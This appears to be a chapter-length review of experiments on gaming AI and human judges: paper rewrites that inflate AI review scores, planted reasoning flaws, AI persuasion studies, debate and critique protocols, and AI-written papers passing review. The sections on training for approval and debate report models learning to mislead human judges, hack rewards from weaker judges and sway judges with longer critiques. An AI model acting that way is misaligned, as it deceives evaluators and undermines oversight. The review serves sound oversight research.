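Across all these rewrites, the average change in score was almost zero (0.003 points under ordinary reviewing instructions and 0.020 under strict ones). Presentation still affected scores, though. Versions that played up their evidence scored 0.59 points higher than versions of the same papers that played it down, and were 13 percentage points more likely to get a 6 or above, which on this scale means an acceptable paper. When the rewriters made all six bolder changes at once, one model's versions gained 0.38 points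 on average and the other's only 0.03.

The strict instructions asked for concrete evidence behind any high rating and told the AI reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. They lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not make them less sensitive to style. The average gap between the bolder and the more cautious versions grew slightly, from 0.27 to 0.34 points.

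Keeping the failures matters because AI reviewers' scores are noisy. Under ordinary instructions, papers that a reviewer had first rated between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points after they were rewritten to play up their evidence, while papers first rated between 8 and 10 lost 0.19. Li and colleagues note that some of this may be regression to the mean. A paper that got an unusually low score by chance will probably get a higher one next time, even if the text stays the same. An author who tried many rewrites and reported only the improvements would therefore exaggerate the effect of rewriting.

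Control over content was also imperfect in this study. The rewriters had instructions to keep the methods, results and meaning, but the automatic checks covered only things like citations, labels and code, so some of the bolder versions may claim more than the originals.

### Do clearer papers deserve higher scores?

One could object that a clearer paper is a better paper and should get a higher score. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable, but reply that these rewrites added no experiments and aimed at the reviewer's preferences rather than at substance. That reply is incomplete, because a fair reviewer can see merits in a clear text that a muddled one hid, and might then raise the score for soundness as well.

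A preference for clear writing explains the results of Li and colleagues less well. Their reviewers scored presentation, soundness and contribution separately. Playing up the evidence or the novelty changed the soundness and contribution scores more than the presentation score. Simpler vocabulary and sentences, which many readers would find clearer, made almost no difference.

Some of these changes affect meaning as well as style. "Our method works" is a stronger claim than "our method may work", and a reader who takes the author's word has a reason to value it more highly. A careful reviewer with access to the results would work out how strong a claim they support and mark down a version that went beyond it. Instead, the AI reviewers took off 0.35 points on average when authors stated their novelty cautiously. If AI reviewers of philosophy behave similarly, an author who writes that crabs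 "probably" feel pain could score lower than one who has the same evidence but writes that they do.

Neither study asked human referees to score the rewritten papers. People may also be swayed by confident writing, so these experiments can't show whether AI reviewers are more easily swayed than people.

### AI reviews resemble one another

A panel of AI reviewers would give some protection if different rewrites fooled different members, so Baumann and colleagues also measured how similar AI reviews are. They used software to turn each review into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that are similar in meaning and language, and compared the lists. Two human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for two AI reviews. The gap was wider for the parts that list weaknesses and ask questions, where the average was 0.658 for human reviews and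 0.835 for AI reviews.

AI reviewers also reused the same phrases from paper to paper. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in real ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1 percent.

Part of this similarity arises because two models with identical instructions wrote all the AI reviews in the experiment. A detector classed 21 percent of 75,800 real ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated. Reviews of different papers were only slightly more alike in that group than among the rest (0.486 against 0.467). The measure also doesn't show whether two similar-sounding reviews make the same criticism.

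The difference is clearer in the scores. On the 60 papers, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49, while those of two human reviewers had a correlation of only 0.14. The scores suggest that the two AIs share some preferences that human reviewers don't have, although 60 papers are too few to be confident. If the AIs just measured the same quality as human reviewers with less noise, the correlation between an AI's score and a human's should be about 0.26 (the square root of 0.49 × 0.14), but it was 0.15.

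Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. Among the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82 percent of the time. For average AI scores, the figure was 71 percent. Using all the reviews together gave 88 percent. These figures partly reflect the reviews' influence on the decisions, since the committee had the reviews when it decided.

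Li and colleagues found that AI reviewers agreed more about which papers were good than about which papers gained from rewriting. A mixed panel could therefore average out some of the effect of rewriting on a particular paper's score. But the reviewers generally preferred bolder claims and a stronger emphasis on evidence, and averaging can't remove a shared preference.

### A judge that barely reacts to rewording

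One AI judge of philosophical arguments did much better on the wording test. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how the researchers behind LMCA, the collection of expert-rated objections, trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B on those ratings. The model rates each objection from 0 to 9. The researchers average all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of using the single digit it would print. The same text therefore always gets the same rating, whereas a model that first writes out its reasoning can reach a different rating each time.

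Qwen lost little accuracy when it skipped the written reasoning. This fits Cooper and colleagues' finding that reasoning didn't usually help earlier models on this task. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 lost more accuracy without written reasoning.

The researchers trained Qwen on part of the expert ratings and tested it on the rest. They did this five times, dividing the data differently each time, and measured how far Qwen's ordering of objections differed from the experts'. Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8. On one of the five divisions, they also trained Qwen for four times as long, and the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.053.

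The untrained and trained judges' ratings barely changed when the researchers rewrote the objections. The trained judge also kept its advantage on the rewrites, so it had not simply memorised phrases that go with high or low ratings. On Mandarin translations, the ratings were noisier, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions of the data. Stopping training too early may explain this. The longer training brought the Mandarin error down to 0.055, almost the same as in English, though that result comes from one division.

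However, the untrained Qwen's ratings were often badly wrong, even though they were stable. Among objections in one test set that experts had rated 0.1 or lower out of 1, it gave 0.9 or more to 29 percent of the 58 written by language models and 10 percent of the 42 written by people. After training, it gave none of them such a high score.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the difference. Qwen may have taken fluent, confident writing as a sign of quality, or the AI-written objections may have been unusually misleading, since LMCA's selection favoured some that AI judges overrate. The stability under rewriting counts against the first explanation if Qwen was responding to particular phrases. But a rewrite can be just as fluent and confident as the original, so the test can't rule that explanation out. A more direct test would be to rewrite the worthless human objections in the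 style of a language model and see whether Qwen's ratings rise.

### Why both results can be right

Li and colleagues' reviewers barely reacted when a rewrite changed only vocabulary and sentence structure, and similar changes did not affect Qwen's ratings. The reviewers did react when a rewrite changed how strongly the paper stated its claims or how much it emphasised its evidence. The Qwen experiment did not deliberately vary these, so it does not show whether Qwen would rate a confident objection higher than a cautious one with the same content.

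The texts also differ. An objection in LMCA is usually short, and the judge reads it next to the position it attacks, so presentation has little room to steer the judge's attention, whereas someone writing a full paper can choose which results readers see first and which stay in a table. Most of Li and colleagues' papers got a single review from each AI under each set of instructions, so individual scores would have varied somewhat by chance even without rewriting. But chance is unlikely to explain the 0.59-point gap, because it is an average over 120 papers, two rewriters and five reviewers.

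To test a judge, an organiser should compare its verdicts on bold and cautious versions of the same argument, because swapping synonyms is too easy a test. Even a judge that passes may fail once an AI has been trained to score well with it. The researchers who trained Qwen suggest using such judges to train AIs that write philosophy, and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

### Breaking the reasoning

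The second test requires damaging an argument without making the damage obvious. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, did this with accepted papers from major AI and language-technology conferences. A language model first traced how each paper's results supported its conclusions, and how those supported its main findings. It then broke one of these links and edited the text to match.

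Some edits damaged a finding by turning a correlation into a cause, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a condition. Others added an unsupported claim to the conclusion drawn from the experiments. A third kind weakened a result so that the paper's conclusion no longer followed, for example by changing a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807. Similarly, if the second premise of the crab argument is changed to "only an animal that trades off a harm against something else it wants can feel the harm", the conclusion no longer follows, because crabs could make the trade-offs and still feel nothing.

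The researchers also made neutral versions, with changes such as British spelling for American, passive sentences for active ones, small language mistakes or a different layout. They had 391 damaged and 540 neutral versions of 133 papers. Twelve automatic reviewers reviewed these and the originals. If the reviewers detected the damage, they should have commented more on soundness, written fewer positive statements and given lower scores. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to the damage than to the neutral edits on any of these measures.

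Dycke and Gurevych used an artificial reviewer to check whether their test was sensitive enough to find a difference. They reworded reviews of the original papers and, for each damaged version, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The test easily detected this reviewer's reaction on all three measures.

They also compared the size of the reactions by dividing the gap between the average reaction to damage and the average reaction to neutral edits by the spread of the reactions to neutral edits. The result was 1.70 for the artificial reviewer and 0.13 for the best real one. If the reactions follow bell curves of equal width, someone trying to tell a damaged version from a neutral one from the reactions alone would be right about 89 percent of the time with the artificial reviewer and 54 percent with the best real one, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

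The neutral edits had little effect on average, but they changed the content of individual reviews. Dycke and Gurevych compared the points in a review of the original with those in a review of a neutral version. Depending on the reviewer, only 27 to 57 percent of all the points appeared in both. A change of spelling or layout could therefore alter much of an author's feedback, even though a broken inference did not make the feedback more critical than usual.

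This result may not apply directly to current AI reviewers, for several reasons. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are far behind those of October 2026. The damaged papers had fewer than three edits each on average, and a reviewer might notice one and still consider other problems more important. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that about 90 percent of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about individual cases, such as whether adding "significant" made a claim unsound.

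How well a model finds errors also depends on the kind of error. Dycke and Gurevych discuss an earlier report that GPT-4o-mini found around 40 percent of the errors in a set of papers. They think it did well because finding many of those errors required knowledge more than reasoning. A model can spot a mistake in a standard formula if it has learned the correct one. Checking whether a new paper's conclusion follows from its results takes reasoning, and so does checking a new philosophical argument.

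### Human reviewers and neutral rewriting

The researchers who checked the damaged papers disagreed even though the edits were highlighted for them. This suggests that human referees, who would first have to find the edits, might also miss many of them. None of these experiments gave the same altered texts to human referees and AI reviewers, so they can't show which would do better. Dycke and Gurevych cite a separate 2025 study that used altered papers to examine how people reason while reviewing. It found that AI helped people with steps that need background knowledge. On that basis, Dycke and Gurevych recommend that people and AIs write reviews together.

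These experiments use rewriting to test judges, but none tests whether a neutral rewriting step between the author and the reviewer protects the review. Researchers could easily test this by having a different model restate the 60 original papers and their higher-scoring rewrites in plain language, then measuring how much of the 0.45-point gap remained. Neutral restatement could tone down the emphasis, but a faithful rewriter would copy the invented accuracy figures. Restatement might also hide what is unusual about a paper. The score-seeking rewrites made the papers' abstracts and introductions more alike, and using a single rewriter for every submission could do the same.

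Dycke and Gurevych recommend testing automatic reviewers on several neutral versions of each paper and reporting the average. An organiser could do the same with a single submission. Averaging the scores of five neutral versions would remove more than half of the random variation due to wording, if that variation is independent across versions. It would not correct a preference that affects all five scores in the same direction.

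A panel's organiser could run both tests at once by preparing four versions of an argument: sound and cautious, sound and bold, broken and cautious, broken and bold. Each version would go to different reviewers. The most revealing comparison is the sound, cautious version against the broken, bold one. Suppose an AI reviewer takes off 0.4 points for a broken inference and adds 0.59 for bold presentation, the gap that Li and colleagues found for emphasis on evidence. The broken argument would then score 0.19 points higher, even though the reviewer had reacted to the flaw.

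## Experiments in which an AI argues and a human judges

Nearly all the reviewers in the rewriting experiments were AIs, but other researchers have tested human judges by having AIs argue with them directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities, first released its results in June 2026.

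### How far an AI moves people

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, so they were blinded judges. The AI partners, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had instructions to persuade by giving information. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

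People who talked to an AI moved about 13 points further towards the stance than the control group did. Every group of human persuaders produced a smaller shift.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
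| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and the other leads from all three together.

The human debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who came back for coaching spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers estimated each human's persuasiveness separately, and no one's estimate exceeded the AI's average.

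In the fourth experiment, an AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A review panel that votes soon after reading votes when the argument is most persuasive. An organiser could ask for a second verdict some weeks later, although nobody has shown that this would help specialists.

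### Limiting what reviewers receive

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The likely reason is that the restricted AI made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. People were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up.

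This is a good reason to limit how many factual claims an AI may present to a panel. If checking a claim takes ten minutes, checking 37 takes more than six hours and checking 12 takes two. With 12 claims, an organiser could check every one instead of a sample.

However, the experiment restricted length and speed together. Someone reviewing an essay can read as slowly as they like, so any benefit from slowing the AI down wouldn't carry over. Even with the restriction, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, the most persuasive human group. A strict length limit also gives an author an excuse to leave out contrary evidence. One solution is to limit the main argument but require a separate list of the best evidence against it, which doesn't count toward the limit.

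### Persuading the public and deceiving a specialist

These results don't show that an AI could get a false argument past an expert panel. The participants were judging policy stances, which have no agreed right answer, so changing their minds wasn't necessarily a mistake, and some may have done so because they had learned something true. They also had no particular reason to resist persuasion, whereas a referee can take days, look up the sources and expect colleagues to question the verdict.

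The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less. The difference is modest, but well-informed members of the public are still far from being specialists, and the comparison measures only the AI's lead over humans, not its whole effect.

Specialists are experts in only some of what they read, though. An ethicist may be an expert on whether pain matters morally but know no more than anyone else about how crabs respond to shocks. On that question, the ethicist is in much the same position as the people in the experiment and needs someone to check the facts.

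### Training for approval

A persuasive AI is more worrying if it is just as persuasive when it is wrong. The best-known evidence that training can make this worse is still a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people accepted more of an AI's wrong answers after it was trained. When people judged programs the AI had written, their error rate across correct and incorrect programs rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained AI's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

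The trained AI's mistakes were harder to see. Before training, the AI sometimes began by defending one answer to a reading question and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or carefully selected quotations were more convincing. Its programs had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so judges relied on tests instead of following the code. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained AI's program passed 58.3 percent, but the judge could easily find its mistake.

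Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses an AI's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the AI in this study. A method that catches deliberately trained flaws may therefore miss errors that arise when an AI is trained to win human approval.

Later criticism makes the experiment's numbers hard to rely on. Besides the missing passages in the reading task, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the software cut short about 35 percent of the programming prompts and limited the AI's output to 384 tokens (word fragments). An AI with so little space might learn to write dense, unreadable code even if it gained nothing by confusing anyone. Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment with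 these problems fixed.

In a newer experiment with an AI judge, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the share of correct answers started to fall, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This judge saw the whole problem, so the missing information that spoiled the earlier reading experiment can't explain the result. Training against a weaker judge can therefore teach a model to win approval for wrong answers even when the judge has all the relevant information. Training against human judges would likely have a similar effect, but its size is unknown.

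### Debate against a single adviser

One proposed remedy is debate. In the version Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each AI can point out the other's mistakes. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so that an AI trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

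Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge can often ask it questions. In most experiments the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right only half the time. This makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. The setup is a reasonable model of an AI that may be lying, but a poor model of one that is usually right.

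Short debates in 2022 didn't help human judges. The first encouraging results came in 2023 and 2024, when judges did better after a debate than with a single adviser. The debaters could read a long story that the judges couldn't see. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can bring that evidence back. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage was smaller when judges could read the story themselves. This suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better reasoning.

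Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people who already had strong opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease. The AI was GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was clear for people with mainstream views (71.1 against 55.9 percent), but for the sceptics it could have been due to chance (69.0 against 64.3 percent).

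The single-adviser sessions also show that arguing for the truth gave an adviser only a modest advantage. Correct advisers changed the minds of judges who were wrong 75 percent of the time, while wrong advisers changed the minds of judges who were right 51 percent of the time. If advisers are right and wrong equally often, seeing one win over a judge who disagreed with it raises the odds that it is right by a factor of only about 1.5.

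Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After hearing one adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying "50 percent."

### The newest test with human judges

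*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test with 507 people. Each chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the basic debate condition, participants then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

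Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate, a statistically significant improvement. With a single adviser it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The debate group started below 50 percent, so its score would have improved even if people had only lost faith in mistaken beliefs and then guessed. Its final percentage corresponds to 53 right answers from 92 people, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The single-adviser group had a different starting point and about 80 members, so the nine-point gap between the two groups at the end could also be due to chance. The study supports the earlier result that debate does some good, but it doesn't show that people can reliably use debate to find the truth.

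The results on groups may be more useful to an organiser. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate verdicts by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65.3 percent. Some of the same people also discussed the question with others for three to ten minutes after the debate, but their individual accuracy hardly changed (63.0 percent before the discussion, 62.2 percent after). Experts with more time might gain more from talking, but this result is a reason to collect separate verdicts first. People who were at least 75 percent sure after the debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone.

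The same debates helped AI judges much less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues also had AIs discuss their verdicts in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. The mixed panels varied in assigned personalities as well as models, so the mix of models may not fully explain the difference.

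### When the AI is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is unlike the AIs people normally use. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions and access to a version of GPT-4 that answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, and the other half went straight to talking with it.

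Reading both sides helped people on the questions that the AI had got wrong, but it gave no overall advantage because the AI got far fewer questions wrong than right. Suppose that the AI is right 75 percent of the time and that, without the extra arguments, people accept 95 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. They will be right about 76 percent of the time. If reading both sides makes them more doubtful, they might accept 88 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. They would then catch twice as many errors but still be right about 76 percent of the time, because they would also reject more right answers.

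Whether a panel should use doubtful readers depends on what the panel is for. Someone who wants quick answers to ordinary questions could simply believe the AI. A panel worried about manipulation should prefer doubtful readers, since accepting a bad argument may do far more harm than delaying a good one.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people check the AI's long answers by doing research online. One group also got the AI's advice on how to check its claims, but this didn't help overall. People in both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. They may have looked mainly for confirmation. If so, someone checking the claim about crabs would search for the experiment the AI cited, find it and feel reassured, without searching for a failed attempt to repeat it. A zoologist who hasn't seen the argument would be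 less likely to search in this one-sided way.

The same researchers reanalysed a 2022 study in which people working with an AI had outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the AI were less likely to be right. Much of the original gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise believing the AI. That strategy works well as long as people know things the AI doesn't, but it doesn't require them to be able to spot a bad argument.

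### Whether critics find real flaws

A written critique is a simpler alternative to a full debate. One AI writes the argument, another looks for faults, and the judge reads both. The evidence that this helps people is encouraging but limited. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people who read AI-written critiques of a summary found about 50 percent more flaws than people without them. That increase could still leave most of the flaws unfound, for example if it raised the number a person noticed from two out of ten to three.

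Summaries are also easier to check than specialist work. *FindTheFlaws*, released in March 2025, provides harder material. It contains five sets of questions and long answers, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed that an answer was sound or marked its errors. AIs wrote some of the flawed answers after being told to include mistakes, and experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote these answers.

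Marking the errors lets researchers check whether a critic has found the real problem. This matters because a judge can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. A reviewer might reject the argument about oaks because it sounds sentimental, without noticing that it uses "interest" in two senses. If the researcher records only the verdict, that counts as a success, but the same reviewer would accept a drier version with the same fault.

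Recchia and colleagues used the answers to test AI critics rather than to see whether critiques help people. The models' performance varied widely, and human experts did better than the best model on some tasks. Those models are well over a year old, so newer ones may compare differently with experts. The dataset includes no philosophy, and an expert can identify an error in a medical answer with more confidence than one in an argument about moral status.

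*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested critics with AI judges on programs and puzzles. It found an improvement with three of five combinations of models, and no effect with the other two. In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong answers that these judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt.

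This suggests that a human panel's critic should know more than the judges about whatever is in doubt, which is another reason to prefer a forester to a sixth ethicist for the argument about oaks. The result also suggests that one good independent critique could replace a long exchange, saving the panel's time and giving a persuasive author fewer chances to reply.

Critics can manipulate judges too. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, they rewarded it for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. In early attempts its critiques grew longer, and it soon won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe whichever side wrote more. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though they note that a critic sometimes needs more space to explain a subtle point.

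With the limit in place, the critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, and the trained AI's best score was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic. An AI trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The two-point gain is small, but the longer-lasting accuracy would matter a great deal in philosophy, where a developer has no correct answers to use in deciding when to stop training. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the author reply to the critique made up for this. The reply therefore had some value during training, although further rounds didn't help the judges in the other study.

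*FindTheFlaws* raises the problem that some good judgements are hard to explain, which better critics wouldn't solve. An AI that predicts the next word in a document may be right because of thousands of small patterns it can't put into words, and a worse answer might be easier to defend. Rewarding the AI for winning arguments would then teach it to give the worse answer. Philosophers are in a similar position when they are sure that a case is a counterexample but can't say which principle it supports. A panel that counts only what someone can argue for will tend to undervalue such judgements, but if it accepts unexplained intuitions from an AI, it is trusting the AI without checking its work.

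### Arguments too large to search

A critic may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a question into many smaller claims in such a way that exactly one is false but neither side can tell which.

The paper illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater says that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater could divide all the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claim, for each range, that the number has no factor there. One of these claims is false, because one range contains the smaller prime. A fast test shows whether a number is prime, so the honest debater knows that one of the claims must be false. But finding the false claim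 means finding the factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for very large numbers. If the honest debater has to pick one claim to attack, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

Philosophy has much smaller versions of this problem. Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a tortoise with a head start. People knew the conclusion was false long before they agreed on what was wrong with the argument. If an AI wrote an argument with a thousand plausible steps, a reader might be unable to find the bad one. Philosophers also often lack a quick way to check a conclusion, like the fast test for primes. If an argument reached a surprising conclusion about the moral status of trees, one of its steps could be wrong, or people could have been wrong about trees.

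In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims as before. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, so the honest side no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the two argue about that claim in the same way, breaking it into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can decide.

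In the example, the estimator could give every claim a probability of 99.9 percent, which is right on average because one in a thousand is false. To challenge an estimate profitably, the prover would have to show that it is badly wrong, which requires identifying the false claim. The prover can't do that, so the dishonest debater's trick works against it. The estimates already cast doubt on the whole argument, because if the claims were independent, a thousand of them at 99.9 percent would have only a 37 percent chance of all being true.

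The method assumes that the two AIs have similar computing power, because a much stronger prover might find the false claim after all. It also assumes that the judge can decide the smallest claims correctly and that the argument is stable, so that tiny errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer. The argument about primes isn't stable. If the estimate were 99.99 percent instead of 99.9, the chance that all thousand claims were true would rise from 37 to 90 percent. An honest prover must therefore find an argument for the truth that doesn't depend on such small differences, and for some questions there may not be one.

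A short philosophical argument partly avoids this difficulty, because with ten steps the same change in the estimates would move the overall probability only from 99 to 99.9 percent. But nobody can estimate the probability of a moral premise to a tenth of a percentage point. If one careful reader gives each of ten steps a 90 percent chance of being true and another gives each 80 percent, the first should think the whole argument has a 35 percent chance of being sound and the second 11 percent. Splitting the argument into smaller steps won't necessarily bring them closer. In the case of the crabs, they may disagree about whether trading off a shock against a good shell is a sign of feeling, and that claim can hardly be split further.

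## AI-written research in front of real reviewers

Debate and organised criticism take time that most referees don't have. A journal or conference usually sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who read it alongside their other work and write reports for an editor. Referees miss many mistakes in human research, so their record there is a useful baseline for how well they review AI research.

### How many errors referees find

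Medical researchers have measured how well reviewers find errors by planting some in manuscripts. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two. Reviewers who didn't know who had written the paper were less likely to recommend rejection than those who did, but there was no clear difference in how many weaknesses the two groups found.

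In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers had taken a short training course, which made little difference.

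If a referee has a 29 percent chance of noticing any given major error (2.58 out of 9), two independent referees would together notice half of the errors and five would notice 82 percent. In practice they would notice fewer, because some errors are much easier to see than others and a second referee will often find the same easy one. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected Schroter's papers had noticed that the patients' assignment to treatments was biased. But a referee who has found one fatal flaw may not bother to list the rest, so the figures probably understate how much reviewers noticed.

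Referees also disagree about which papers are good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where the organisers had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The committees did better than chance, though not by a wide margin. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on 37.5 percent, and a rerun would have rejected three quarters of the accepted papers.

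NeurIPS also tells referees to examine a paper's core arguments without verifying every line, so a referee could follow that instruction and still miss an invented number in a table.

### Automated papers that passed review

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana announced the AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out a whole research project and write it up for about 15 dollars a paper. In 2025, reviewers assessed three papers by the next version, The AI Scientist-v2, for a workshop at ICLR, the conference whose submissions researchers used in the rewriting experiments. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Sakana put the usual acceptance rate at 60 to 70 percent for workshops and 20 to 30 percent for main conferences, and judged that none of the three papers was good enough for ICLR's main conference.

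Later in 2025, the company Intology reported that ACL, a major conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings. People had helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

These acceptances show that an automated system can sometimes pass real review, but they are weak evidence of how often. One success in three tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each paper had a 5 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have a 64 percent chance of at least one acceptance.

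*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developments up to June 2026 and concluded that fully automated systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of major venues. They can still create a lot of work for referees. One system, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. With four reviews per paper and three hours per review, refereeing them would take 1,200 hours.

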